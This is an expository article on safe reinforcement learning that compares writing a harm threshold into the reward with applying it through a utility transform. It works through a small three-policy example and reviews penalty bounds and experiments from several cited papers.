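# Where to put a safety threshold in reinforcement learning: in the reward or in a utility transform

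## Rewards, returns and the three levels at which a threshold can act

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and changes its behaviour to make the total as large as possible. Engineers use the method to control robots, cool data centres, plan medical treatment and fine-tune language models. In most of these jobs, people also care about some harm the agent can cause, such as wear on a machine, a flood downstream or a side effect in a patient. Very often they can tolerate the harm only up to a certain limit.

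A designer can build such a limit into the reward, so that the agent loses reward for a step with too much harm. Alternatively, the reward can simply measure what happened, and the designer can apply the limit afterwards through a function that scores the accumulated result. A third option, close to both, is to constrain the average amount of harm. The same numerical limit can produce different behaviour under each of these options, even though they can look equivalent.

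### The agent, its rewards and its returns

The standard mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that gives a number after each step. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. This matters for safety limits because the agent chooses its next action without information about the damage it has already done, unless the designer includes that damage in the state.

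A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives a probability for each action in every state. A run, also called an episode, is one complete attempt at the task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, separates tasks that stop at a terminal state from continual tasks, where the agent may go on forever and an average reward replaces the sum. Continual tasks have no complete runs, so a limit on the total per run makes sense only for tasks that end.

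The return is the sum of a run's rewards, with later ones discounted if the designer so chooses. For rewards $R_0, R_1, \dots, R_{T-1}$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R_t .$$

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a smaller $\gamma$ makes the agent concentrate more on immediate rewards and less on future ones. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and we can naturally interpret $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step.

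Discounting can, however, let a serious accident pass a limit on harm. Suppose $\gamma = 0.6$ and the agent causes an accident of 30 units in its fifth step. The accident adds only $30 \times 0.6^4 \approx 3.9$ to the discounted total, so it stays under a limit of 4 that the designer probably set to exclude this kind of event. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) argue in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the discount rate does not come from the environment. Two agents with different rates can arrive at different best policies for the same MDP, so a designer who chooses a rate is making a claim about what the user wants. One precaution is to use separate discount factors for the task and the harm, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) do in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The example further down avoids the problem by setting $\gamma = 1$, which means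 no discounting.

Nothing forces the reward to be a single number. In multi-objective reinforcement learning it is a list, or vector, with one entry for each thing that somebody cares about. Two entries will do here: the task reward $x_t$ and the damage $d_t$ in step $t$, so that $\mathbf{R}_t = (x_t, d_t)$. Without discounting, the return of a run is then also a pair, $\mathbf{G} = (X, D)$, the total earned and the total damage. (Much of the literature enters harms with a minus sign, so that more is always better. A plain count of damage is easier to follow.)

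Keeping the two totals separate is useful even without a limit. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has destroyed a vase. If the agent learned from a single reward, an engineer who asks why it did not swerve finds only that swerving had a value 3.451 lower. With separate totals, the engineer can see that swerving would have nearly eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The engineer can then question the decision. The agent may have overestimated the risk to the dog, or the estimate may have been right and a 0.5% risk of a harmless bump was worth taking.

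The drawback of the separation is that pairs have no complete order. When one policy earns more reward and another does less damage, the two vectors don't determine which is better, so someone has to make that judgement.

### Where the utility function goes

A utility function $u$ supplies it. It takes a list of numbers (task reward and damage, say) and gives back a single number for how good that combination is for the user. The simplest kind is linear, $u(x,d) = x - w\,d$, where $w$ is a fixed price per unit of damage. A limit has a different shape. With a limit of 4, one way to write it is

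$$u(x,d) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } d \le 4,\\ x - P & \text{if } d > 4,\end{cases}$$

where $P$ is a fixed deduction. Up to 4 units, damage costs nothing. Beyond 4 it costs $P$, whether the excess is one unit or a thousand.

The function can apply to single steps, whole runs or averages over many runs. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, set out these three options under names that are standard or becoming so. In these names, "scalarised" means that $u$ has turned a vector into a single number.

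*Returns of scalarised rewards* (RSR) applies the function to each step's reward and adds up the results:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, u(\mathbf{R}_t)\Big].$$

*Expected scalarised returns* (ESR) first adds up the run, then applies the function to the total, then averages over runs:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[u\Big(\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{R}_t\Big)\Big].$$

*Scalarised expected returns* (SER) adds up each run, averages over runs, and applies the function once, to the average:

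$$\max_\pi\ u\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{R}_t\Big]\Big).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the expected value, the average over all the runs that policy $\pi$ might produce, each weighted by its probability.

Ordinary single-objective reinforcement learning uses RSR by default, and it suits harms that should be judged one event at a time. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car hitting things, where the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact and many gentle bumps do not add up to a crash. Their example for ESR is a patient who undergoes a course of treatment once. A good average across many patients does not help someone whose own treatment has gone badly. Their example for SER is a company that processes many video-editing jobs every day and cares about average power consumption, throughput and latency rather than the results of any single job.

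Either SER or ESR can be the right criterion in the same environment, depending on the consequences of each outcome. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter who makes the same journey every morning, with the same roads and timetable. If the employer is relaxed about starting times, early days make up for late ones, so the average is what counts and SER is the right criterion. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to succeed on its own, so ESR is the right criterion.

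With a linear utility function none of this matters. The three formulas perform the same operations (apply $u$, add over steps, average over runs) in different orders, and a weighted sum can change places with other sums and with averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (x_t - w\,d_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[X - w\,D] = \mathbb{E}[X] - w\,\mathbb{E}[D].$$

The left-hand side is RSR, the middle is ESR and the right-hand side is SER. *AETDICE* (2026), a paper on non-linear multi-objective learning, concludes that under a linear utility the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward, $x_t - w\,d_t$.

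The exchange is not valid for a threshold. Suppose a run has two steps, does 3 units of damage in each, and loses $P$ if it exceeds a limit of 4. It loses nothing if each step is scored separately, but loses $P$ if its total of 6 is scored. The order of averaging matters just as much. If half of a policy's runs do no damage and the other half do 6, the average is 3, so the policy loses nothing under SER. Under ESR it loses $P$ in half of the runs, or $P/2$ on average. SER can also be the harsher of the two. If the damaging runs do 10 instead of 6, the average is 5, and the policy loses all of $P$ under SER but still only $P/2$ under ESR.

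### One limit, three behaviours

The following example has only three policies, to keep the arithmetic short. Every run has five steps, and the limit on damage is 4.

| Policy | Task return | Damage in a run | Largest damage in one step | Mean damage per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 14 | 15 (3 in every step) | 3 | 15 |
| Gamble | 12 | none in 90% of runs, one accident of 30 in the other 10% | 30 | 3 |
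| Careful | 10 | 4 (all in one step) | 4 | 4 |

The task returns are the same in every run, whether or not there is an accident. The designer wants the policy that earns the most among those that stay within the limit. Wachi and colleagues survey the forms that safety constraints take in the literature, and they give a formal version of each of the three readings below. Each reading puts the same number in a different place.

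Suppose first that the limit is a step-level threshold, so no step may do more than 4 units of damage, or $\mathbb{P}(d_t \le 4) = 1$ for every $t$. Rough never does more than 3 in a step, and Careful does 4 once, so both pass. Gamble fails because of its accident. The best policy left is Rough, with 14, but it does 15 units of damage in every run, nearly four times the per-step limit.

As an average-level threshold, the limit requires $\mathbb{E}[D] \le 4$. Rough now fails by a wide margin, while Gamble passes with a mean of 3 and Careful with exactly 4. Gamble is preferred because it earns more, even though one in ten of its runs contains an accident more than seven times the size of the limit.

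The run-level threshold, $\mathbb{P}(D \le 4) = 1$, requires the total to stay within 4 in every run. Rough exceeds 4 in every run, and Gamble does so in one run in ten. Only Careful meets the threshold, and it earns the least of the three.

The utility formulas give the same three answers. With $P = 100$ in the function above, they come out as follows.

| Policy | RSR (each step) | ESR (each run) | SER (the average) |
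|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | **14** | −86 | −86 |
| Gamble | 2 | 2 | **12** |
| Careful | 10 | **10** | 10 |

Gamble's 2 in the ESR column is its 12 minus a tenth of the 100-point penalty, since one run in ten contains a breach. The column therefore deducts points in proportion to the probability of a breach and does not impose a fully strict limit. Careful scores higher than Gamble there for any penalty $P$ above 20, but Gamble would score higher if $P$ were below 20.

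A fixed penalty per unit of damage cannot reproduce this result. Under the linear function, the three policies score $14 - 15w$, $12 - 3w$ and $10 - 4w$. Rough is best while $w$ is below one sixth, and Gamble is best for every larger $w$. Careful is never best, however large $w$ is, because on average Gamble both earns more and does less damage. For the same reason, Careful scores below Gamble under any utility of the average return that rises with earnings and falls with damage. Careful's advantage is that its runs are all alike, which the average return does not show.

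Gamble is not necessarily the wrong answer. Suppose the damage is repair cost, and a fleet owner makes a thousand runs and pays for all repairs from one budget. Gamble then does about 3,000 units of damage in total and earns 12,000, while Careful does 4,000 and earns 10,000, so the owner would need another reason to prefer Careful. But if the damage is a dose given to a different patient in each run, about a hundred of the thousand patients get 30 units under Gamble, and the low average does not help them. Rough can also be suitable. If the harm is heat in a motor that cools down between steps, the 3 units per step never build up, and the total of 15 is meaningless.

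The right level for a threshold depends on how the harm accumulates and who it affects. Sometimes more than one level is right. Mertens and colleagues discuss toxic substances that can injure a worker through one day's dose, a month's dose or years of low exposure.

The contrast between Gamble and Careful does not depend on the particular numbers used. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, found the same contrast in an even smaller problem, with one state and two actions. Going left earns a unit of reward, does a unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was. Going right ends the run. If damage must not exceed 5 in any run, the best policy goes left five times and then right, for exactly 5 units of damage each time. If only the expected damage must stay within some figure $c$, the best policy that depends only on the current state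 goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at every step, and its damage varies widely from run to run. For $c = 5$ that probability is 5/6, so the chance of going left at least six times, and thus exceeding 5 units of damage, is $(5/6)^6$, or about 33%, even though the average damage is 5.

Both policies in this small problem have an expected return of 5, so the strict limit does not lower the return here. In the example with Rough, Gamble and Careful, it lowers the return by 2 compared with the average and by 4 compared with the step. Wachi and colleagues expect constraints that must hold with certainty to bring more safety and usually less reward, and "usually" seems right. The strict limit does require memory in the problem of Castellano and colleagues. An agent that cannot tell how often it has already gone left has only one safe policy, which is to go right at once and earn the least.

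As long as damage cannot be negative, a run-level limit implies step-level and average-level limits at the same figure. If no run exceeds 4 in total, then no step can exceed 4, and neither can the average. Neither of these two limits implies the run-level limit or the other. For example, Rough satisfies only the step-level limit and Gamble only the average-level one. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on a run's total is equivalent to a limit on each step that shrinks as the agent uses up its budget. Rough does 3 units of damage in its first step, which leaves 1, so the 3 units of its second step are too many. The agent has to know the remaining budget to apply this shrinking limit, which is why memory comes up again.

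Wachi and colleagues list seven common forms, some of which fall between the levels above. For example, a designer might limit the expected damage in each step, $\mathbb{E}[d_t] \le 4$. Gamble meets this limit because its expected damage is only 3 over the whole run and can't be higher in any single step. "Per step" therefore doesn't fully specify the limit either. The choice between the expected and strict versions doesn't affect the outcome while Rough is available, but without Rough, the designer would get Gamble under the expected version and Careful under the strict one.

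Another intermediate form limits the probability of a breach but not its size. If up to 10% of runs may exceed 4, Gamble is acceptable and is chosen. If only 5% may, Careful is chosen again. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this limit is not equivalent to the average-level limit, although with a suitable choice of cost, a limit on the average implies a limit on the probability. This is because the probability that a run enters an unsafe state at least once is never greater than the expected number of steps it spends in unsafe states. If that expected number is at most 0.05, at most 5% of runs can enter an unsafe state. But a limit on the probability does not imply the same limit on the average. A policy that enters unsafe states in 5% of its runs and spends four steps there each time has an expected number of 0.2, which exceeds 0.05 even though the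 policy meets the 5% limit on the probability.

### Who fixes the limit, and for how long

The example took the figure 4 as given, but in practice whoever writes the reward function usually chooses it. In the process Hayes and colleagues describe, an engineer assigns rewards and penalties to events, trains the agent, looks at what it does, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. They object that the engineer sees only the policies produced by the numbers he or she happened to try. Even a sensible-looking adjustment may not have the intended effect. In a power plant, for example, doubling the reward for output need not double the output.

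Their other objection is about who should decide. A government and the people who live on the shore of a water reservoir should decide how to balance flood risk, irrigation and electricity, and Hayes and colleagues hold that AI engineers should not carry that responsibility for important decisions. Vamplew and colleagues apply the point to agents with a single reward. They want the reward to describe the environment and the utility function to describe the desired outcome. Training can then produce a set of policies for different versions of the utility function, such as versions with different thresholds, and the end-user chooses one after seeing what each policy does.

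The case for this is weaker where the limit is known in advance and unlikely to change. If a regulator has fixed a maximum dose, a single policy trained for that dose may be enough, and Hayes and colleagues themselves recommend learning a single policy when the user's preferences are known and stable. A user who can tighten a limit after training can generally also loosen it, and for some harms that may be a good reason to leave the choice with the developer or the regulator.

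Preferences do change, though. Suppose that somebody lowers the limit from 4 to 3 after training. Rough still qualifies at the step level and Gamble still qualifies at the average level, so in both cases the designer can keep the same policy. At the run level none of the policies qualifies any more, and the agent has to learn a new one. If the limit rises to 15 instead, Rough becomes the best policy at all three levels. Anyone can work this out from the first table without running the policies again, because the table records earnings and damage separately and doesn't apply a limit. This would not be possible if the table gave only a single reward with the deduction for exceeding 4 already included.

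A designer who wants to keep damage to "at most 4" must therefore decide who has the authority to set that limit, whether it applies to each step, each run or the average over many runs, and whether anyone can still change it after training.

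## Writing the threshold into the reward

A designer can write a limit on single steps directly into the reward. The designer defines the unsafe event, such as a step with more than 4 units of damage or a robot falling over, and sets a penalty, which is a negative reward the agent receives when the event happens. The designer also decides whether the event ends the run, then trains the agent with an ordinary algorithm. The RSR column in the earlier example uses this method with a penalty of 100.

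A threshold written into the reward has to depend on an event that can be detected from the current step, such as that step doing more than 4 units of damage. The threshold can apply to the run's total damage so far only if the agent also keeps a running total, as it does when training under a utility transform.

Whether the run ends at the event affects how strongly the agent avoids it. Ending the run removes all the reward the agent would still have received. If that reward is positive, losing it is itself a penalty. But many designers give a small negative reward at every step so that the agent hurries. Ending early then spares the agent the remaining negative rewards, and a quick accident can yield the highest total reward.

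Some standard tasks already contain a hidden safety penalty of this kind. In several simulated walking tasks, the robot receives a constant "alive bonus" at every step until it falls. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) removed this bonus from their tests because it would have built the safety objective into the task reward.

*MOPA*, a paper on safe learning from stored experience, goes further and relies mainly on termination for safety. It defines a process that stops early and has the same optimal value function as the corresponding constrained problem. The value functions can match when no run may break the limit, but not for every limit on an average, because such a limit permits Gamble's occasional accident, and stopping the run there would change what Gamble earns.

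### Why ordinary training still works

The main attraction of a penalty is that the agent still receives one number per step and still maximises the sum. Most learning algorithms rely on this. They estimate $Q^*(s,a)$, the best return the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. When each action has a single certain outcome $s'$, this value satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

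The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. For $\gamma$ below 1, this equation has exactly one solution, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to it. A penalty changes only $r(s,a)$, so the equation keeps its form and the convergence results still hold. These results do not cover large neural networks, which only approximate $Q^*$, but in principle a penalty does not make that problem worse.

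A threshold on the total of a run breaks the equation, which has no place for damage the agent has already done.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) defends penalties by appealing to the "reward hypothesis" in Sutton and Barto's textbook, which holds that we can express any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If so, the paper argues, designers should improve the reward function before adding a separate cost and a new learning objective. This argument is strongest for harms that occur in a single moment, such as a collision, and weaker for harms that accumulate, such as a dose that builds up over a month.

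### A sufficient penalty in a predictable environment

If the penalty for an accident is too small, the agent can get more reward by accepting accidents than by avoiding them. Thomas and colleagues derive a penalty large enough to prevent this under stated conditions.

Thomas and colleagues start with the states that an engineer lists as unsafe. They call another state irrecoverable if it is not itself unsafe but leads to an unsafe state whatever the agent does. For example, a car may be driving so fast and so close to a pedestrian that braking can no longer prevent a collision. The engineer doesn't need to list the irrecoverable states. Listing them would require detailed knowledge of the physics.

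The result rests on four assumptions. Each action has one certain outcome, and the reward always lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. There is also a number $H^*$ such that an accident follows within $H^*$ steps of entering any irrecoverable state. For the car, $H^*$ is at most the time it needs to stop. Finally, once the agent enters an unsafe state, it stays there forever and receives $-C$ in every step.

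The proof compares the best case for an unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one. At best, an unsafe action earns $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps before the trap closes. At worst, a safe action earns $r_{\min}$ forever, because from a safe state the agent can always avoid the trap. Multiplying both returns by $1-\gamma$ gives the condition for the safe action to be better,

$$(1-\gamma^{H^*})\,r_{\max} - \gamma^{H^*} C < r_{\min},$$

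which rearranges to

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound gives the following values.

| Steps to the accident, $H^*$ | Smallest $C$, paid every step | Same penalty as a single payment, $C/(1-\gamma)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 |

The steep rise comes from discounting. When the agent makes its decision, an accident 500 steps away counts for only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, of its full size, so the penalty has to be large enough to offset this discounting. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the bound for 500 steps from 151 to 0.65.

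The right-hand column is for programs that end the run at the accident and apply the penalty once. In the trap, the agent receives the penalty $C$ at every step forever, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a penalty of 0.11 per step adds up to a discounted total of 11. Using $C$ from the formula as a one-time penalty would make it a hundred times too small.

Adding a constant to every reward also changes the bound on $C$. If rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, the agent gives up no positive reward by being in the trap, so $C$ must be larger by 1. For $H^* = 10$, the bound rises from 0.11 to 1.11, even though the shift doesn't change the task.

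The bound is conservative because few tasks involve a choice between the best possible unsafe action and the worst possible safe one, so a smaller penalty often works. The assumptions are harder to satisfy than the inequality, because an agent in training must estimate how its environment behaves.

Thomas and colleagues extend the result to an agent that predicts a set of possible next states and plans for the worst state in the set. If the set always contains the true next state, the agent chooses a safe action wherever some action has a worst-case value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Far from familiar states, the set may have to be so wide that no action reaches that value.

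Their practical algorithm departs from this theory in two ways. It averages over the predictions, because planning for the worst made exploration too cautious. It also looks ahead 10 steps, which Thomas and colleagues chose because it worked slightly better than 5, not because they had measured $H^*$. In tests on four simulated robots, with five training runs per algorithm, it achieved similar or better returns than the alternatives that learn without a predictive model, and it had a fraction of their accidents. These results are good evidence that a planned penalty helps, but they don't confirm the guarantee, which would have meant no accidents once the model was accurate.

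### What happens when outcomes involve chance

In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes. They call an action $p$-safe if the agent can keep the probability of an accident below $p$ afterwards, and $p$-irrecoverable if it can't. They assume that after a $p$-irrecoverable action, an accident follows within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. One of their conditions on the penalty is

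$$C > \frac{r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^H) - (1-p)\,r_{\min}}{q\gamma^H - p}.$$

The sketch doesn't seem to work. Thomas and colleagues note that $q$ can't exceed $p$, so the denominator is negative and dividing by it reverses the inequality. The step before the division shows that no positive $C$ satisfies the condition when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The penalty fails because it lowers the values of actions just above and just below the threshold by almost the same amount. If the threshold is 5% and two actions have accident probabilities of 4.9% and 5.1%, a small difference in task reward is enough to give the riskier one the higher value. A larger penalty widens the gap between these two, but the same problem remains for pairs of actions closer to the threshold.

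Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid the line altogether. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as small as the environment allows, whatever that probability is. They then look for the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe in this sense, and call it the Minmax penalty. Their setting has no discounting, and every run ends either at an acceptable goal or in an unsafe state. The 2023 formula for the reward at an unsafe state is

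$$\min\Big\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{\text{diameter}}{\text{controllability}}\Big\}.$$

The diameter is the largest expected number of steps to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. Controllability measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. Any two policies have a state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and controllability is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. It is 1 in a fully predictable task and approaches 0 as outcomes become random. Intuitively, a long task gives the agent more to gain from ending it early, and an agent with little control needs a strong reason to prefer a slightly safer action.

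Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with a small chain of states. From the start, one action leads to an intermediate state and then to the goal, and the other leads straight to the unsafe state. Every step gives a reward of −1. When transitions are deterministic, the safe route has a total reward of −2. If entering the unsafe state also gives only −1, the unsafe route has the higher total, so the best policy always takes it. The safe route becomes better once the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2. The formula gives the same threshold of −2, since the rewards run from −1 to 0, the diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1.

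### Is the Minmax penalty exact?

The 2023 paper claims that the formula is tight, meaning that any larger penalty guarantees a safe optimal policy and any smaller one makes the optimal policy unsafe. The deterministic chain supports this claim, but the same chain with randomness added does not.

Suppose that each action at the start has the opposite effect with probability $p$, below one half, and that the agent stays stuck in the intermediate state with the same probability at each step. The agent then loses an average of $1 + 1/(1-p)$ in reward on the safe branch and the penalty on the unsafe branch. Since the safer action reaches the safe branch more often, it is the better choice exactly when the penalty exceeds $1 + 1/(1-p)$. The formula, with a diameter of 2 and a controllability of $1-2p$, gives a penalty of $2/(1-2p)$.

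| Probability $p$ of the opposite effect | Penalty from the formula | Penalty actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.11 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 2.67 |

At $p = 0.25$, a penalty of 3 produces the safe policy even though it is below the formula's value. The formula's penalty is therefore sufficient here but larger than necessary, and the excess grows as control gets weaker.

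Nangue Tasse and colleagues seem to have reached a similar view. A later version, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), still defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that works, but only places it between a lower and an upper bound. They add that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Their most recent paper, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), presents the penalty as a simple learning rule.

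The rule has changed little since 2023. During training, the agent keeps track of the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state, and uses the difference as the penalty. It no longer divides by controllability, which makes no difference in a predictable task with a reachable goal, because controllability there is 1. For other tasks, Nangue Tasse and colleagues rely on a feedback effect. Each accident lowers the estimated values, which widens the difference and makes the next penalty larger. This is plausible, but the penalty is not guaranteed to become large enough, or to do so before many accidents have happened. The designer does not have to choose a number, and the rule works with any learning algorithm because it changes only the rewards.

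### Experiments with penalty size

The first experiment in the 2023 paper uses a small grid with a goal, a wall and a patch of lava. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and loses 0.1 per step. With probability 0.25, a random action replaces the one it chose. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained agents with fixed penalties from 0 to 5 for 10,000 runs each, and averaged the results over 70 repetitions. Agents with small penalties entered the lava and finished early. Agents with large penalties stayed out of it but learned more slowly. The learned penalty settled at a good compromise between small and large penalties.

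They also varied the probability of a random action between 0 and 0.5. The learned penalty grew with the randomness, as the theory predicts. The failure rate grew too, because the agent starts next to the lava and a random action can push it in. So even the "safe" policy can fail quite often in a noisy environment.

A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A robot had to reach a goal across a plane with hazards, and any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared their rule with three baselines, averaging results over 10 training runs: TRPO, a standard algorithm with no added safety mechanism; TRPO with an adjustable penalty for collisions; and CPO, an algorithm for constrained problems. The last two had the permitted number of collisions set to 0.

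All three baselines learned short, risky routes, which earned high returns but kept the failure rate relatively high. The learned penalty greatly reduced failures, and the agent still reached its goals, though with lower returns. In a simpler task with one large hazard, extra randomness made little difference to failures or returns.

The results show that a penalty of −1 was too small for this task and that an automatic rule can find a better one. They are less informative about how penalties compare with constraints. Allowing 0 collisions is an unusual setting for the constrained algorithms, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that it was the best they found. They also tried the customary limit of 25, but that limit has no effect when a run ends at its first collision.

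In the version without termination, a robot could pass through hazards and carry on, and it incurred the learned penalty at every unsafe step. The agent again had fewer accidents than the baselines during training, but it struggled to earn rewards while avoiding hazards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't cover this case. A penalty sized for an event that ends the run is probably too large when the agent can incur it many times.

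Thomas and colleagues found the same tradeoff between safety and learning speed. When they fixed $C$ by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer accidents, but the agent learned to earn rewards more slowly because a large penalty makes exploration cautious.

One remedy is to lower the reward for risky actions before an accident happens. Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, keep the bound on $C$ from Thomas and colleagues and add a learned estimate of each action's risk. Their algorithm reduces positive rewards in proportion to that risk. Across seven simulated robot tasks, they report considerably fewer accidents than with six other methods, and higher or competitive returns.

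The drawback is that the reward no longer measures the task. Under the paper's rule, a negative reward shrinks to zero when the estimated risk is zero, so a time penalty disappears where the agent could safely hurry. The designer must also choose an "aggressiveness" setting that trades accidents against performance, which brings back some of the tuning the method was supposed to remove.

### How designers misjudge rewards

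Automatic penalties are attractive partly because people choose penalties badly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight simple checks to the reward functions in published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check was to calculate how often a car could crash before its reward fell below that of a car that never sets off.

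To apply the same check to the example, suppose a policy earns 12 per run and an accident subtracts $P$. An agent that never starts earns nothing, so working is better as long as the probability of an accident is below $12/P$. With $P = 100$, which sounds severe next to earnings of 12, working still has the higher expected reward when accidents happen in 11% of runs. A designer who would accept at most one accident in a million runs would need a penalty of 12 million.

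Most people wouldn't write down that number. They tend to choose a penalty that looks large beside the other rewards, forgetting that the agent multiplies it by a small probability. A penalty of 12 million would correctly express the value of avoiding an accident, but the agent might not be able to learn from it. The experiments above suggest that very large penalties slow learning down, and an agent that meets such a penalty once in a million runs will also have trouble estimating its average effect.

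The per-step penalties and bonuses discussed earlier make the accident penalty even easier to misjudge. Someone who subtracts 1 from the reward at each step to speed up a robot may not realise that this also changes how attractive an early accident is. Designers have to judge the accident penalty against the whole reward function and reassess it whenever they change the task rewards.

### A price on risk is not a limit on risk

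Even a well-chosen penalty can't express a limit such as "at most 5% of runs may have an accident". Rough never triggers the step-level event, so this comparison covers only Gamble and Careful. The best policy switches from Gamble to Careful at a penalty of 20, so the share of runs with an accident drops from 10% to zero. A designer who accepts 5% would do best by using each policy in half of the runs, for an average task return of 11. No penalty makes this mixture the single best choice. At exactly 20, Gamble, Careful and every mixture of them score 10, so training could end with any of them.

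A richer choice of policies softens the jump but doesn't give the designer direct control. Suppose that an agent willing to accept an accident probability of $q$ can earn $10 + 2\sqrt{10q}$. This curve passes through Careful at 0 and Gamble at 10%. With a penalty $P$ the agent maximises

$$10 + 2\sqrt{10q} - Pq,$$

and the best choice is $q = 10/P^2$. A penalty of about 14.1 gives 5%. The designer could find this number by trial and error or by knowing the curve in advance.

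Suppose the task becomes twice as valuable, so all its rewards double while the penalty stays at 14.1. The best choice becomes $q = 40/P^2$, provided the curve continues that far, and the accident rate rises to 20%, four times what it was. A 5% limit on the accident rate would not have changed with the rewards.

The Minmax penalty avoids this dependence by making the accident probability as small as possible, regardless of task rewards. Where accidents are avoidable, that is the right result for harms nobody should risk. But if the environment is so noisy that even the safest policy fails in 8% of runs, the method returns a policy with that failure rate without indicating that it misses a 5% target. The agent will also give up most of the task if doing so reduces its risk from 0.1% to 0.09%.

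Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all unsafe states as equally bad and produces very cautious behaviour, although breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. They suggest giving milder harms a fraction of the full penalty. This would restore some flexibility, but someone would again have to decide how much each harm should count against the reward, and the guarantee covers only the full penalty.

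### Penalising a breach of the average

A more recent group of methods puts the limit itself into the penalty. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose an algorithm called IP3O. It builds on PPO, a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps. Here the penalty no longer enters the reward of a single step. IP3O adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and calculates it from the difference $x$ between the policy's expected total harm and the limit. The penalty is $\eta f(x)$, with

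$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1) & \text{if } x < 0.\end{cases}$$

Above the limit, the penalty grows in proportion to the excess. Below it, $f$ is negative, so the policy receives a bonus. The bonus levels off at $\eta\alpha$, because an unlimited bonus would reward an agent for doing nothing. Hazra and colleagues set $\eta$ to 20 and $\alpha$ to values between 0.1 and 1.

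In the running example, with a limit of 4 and $\alpha = 1$, we subtract the penalty from each task return. Rough exceeds the limit by 11 on average, so it scores $14 - 220 = -206$. Careful is exactly at the limit, so it keeps its score of 10. Gamble averages 3 units of damage, so it earns a bonus of 12.6 and scores 24.6. Because IP3O bases the penalty and bonus on average damage, it makes Gamble look even better than before, despite its accidents of 30 units.

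Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with eight other constrained methods and plain PPO on three collections of simulated robot tasks. They used a limit of 25 in each and trained for 500 rounds of 5,000 steps. IP3O had the lowest violations overall on the tasks with a speed limit ($\alpha = 0.5$) and on a set of ball and car tasks ($\alpha = 1$). On Safety Gymnasium ($\alpha = 0.1$), it was slightly behind the best method. Some of the other methods earned more reward but exceeded the limit of 25.

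In two of the speed-limit tasks, setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 led to higher rewards but frequent violations, while 0.5 gave the best compliance with reasonable rewards. Raising it further brought no significant improvement. Since Hazra and colleagues used a different value for each collection, some of IP3O's advantage may come from this choice. A designer would have to find a suitable value for each new task, so enforcing a limit of "at most 25" still depends on a second number that has no obvious meaning to the user.

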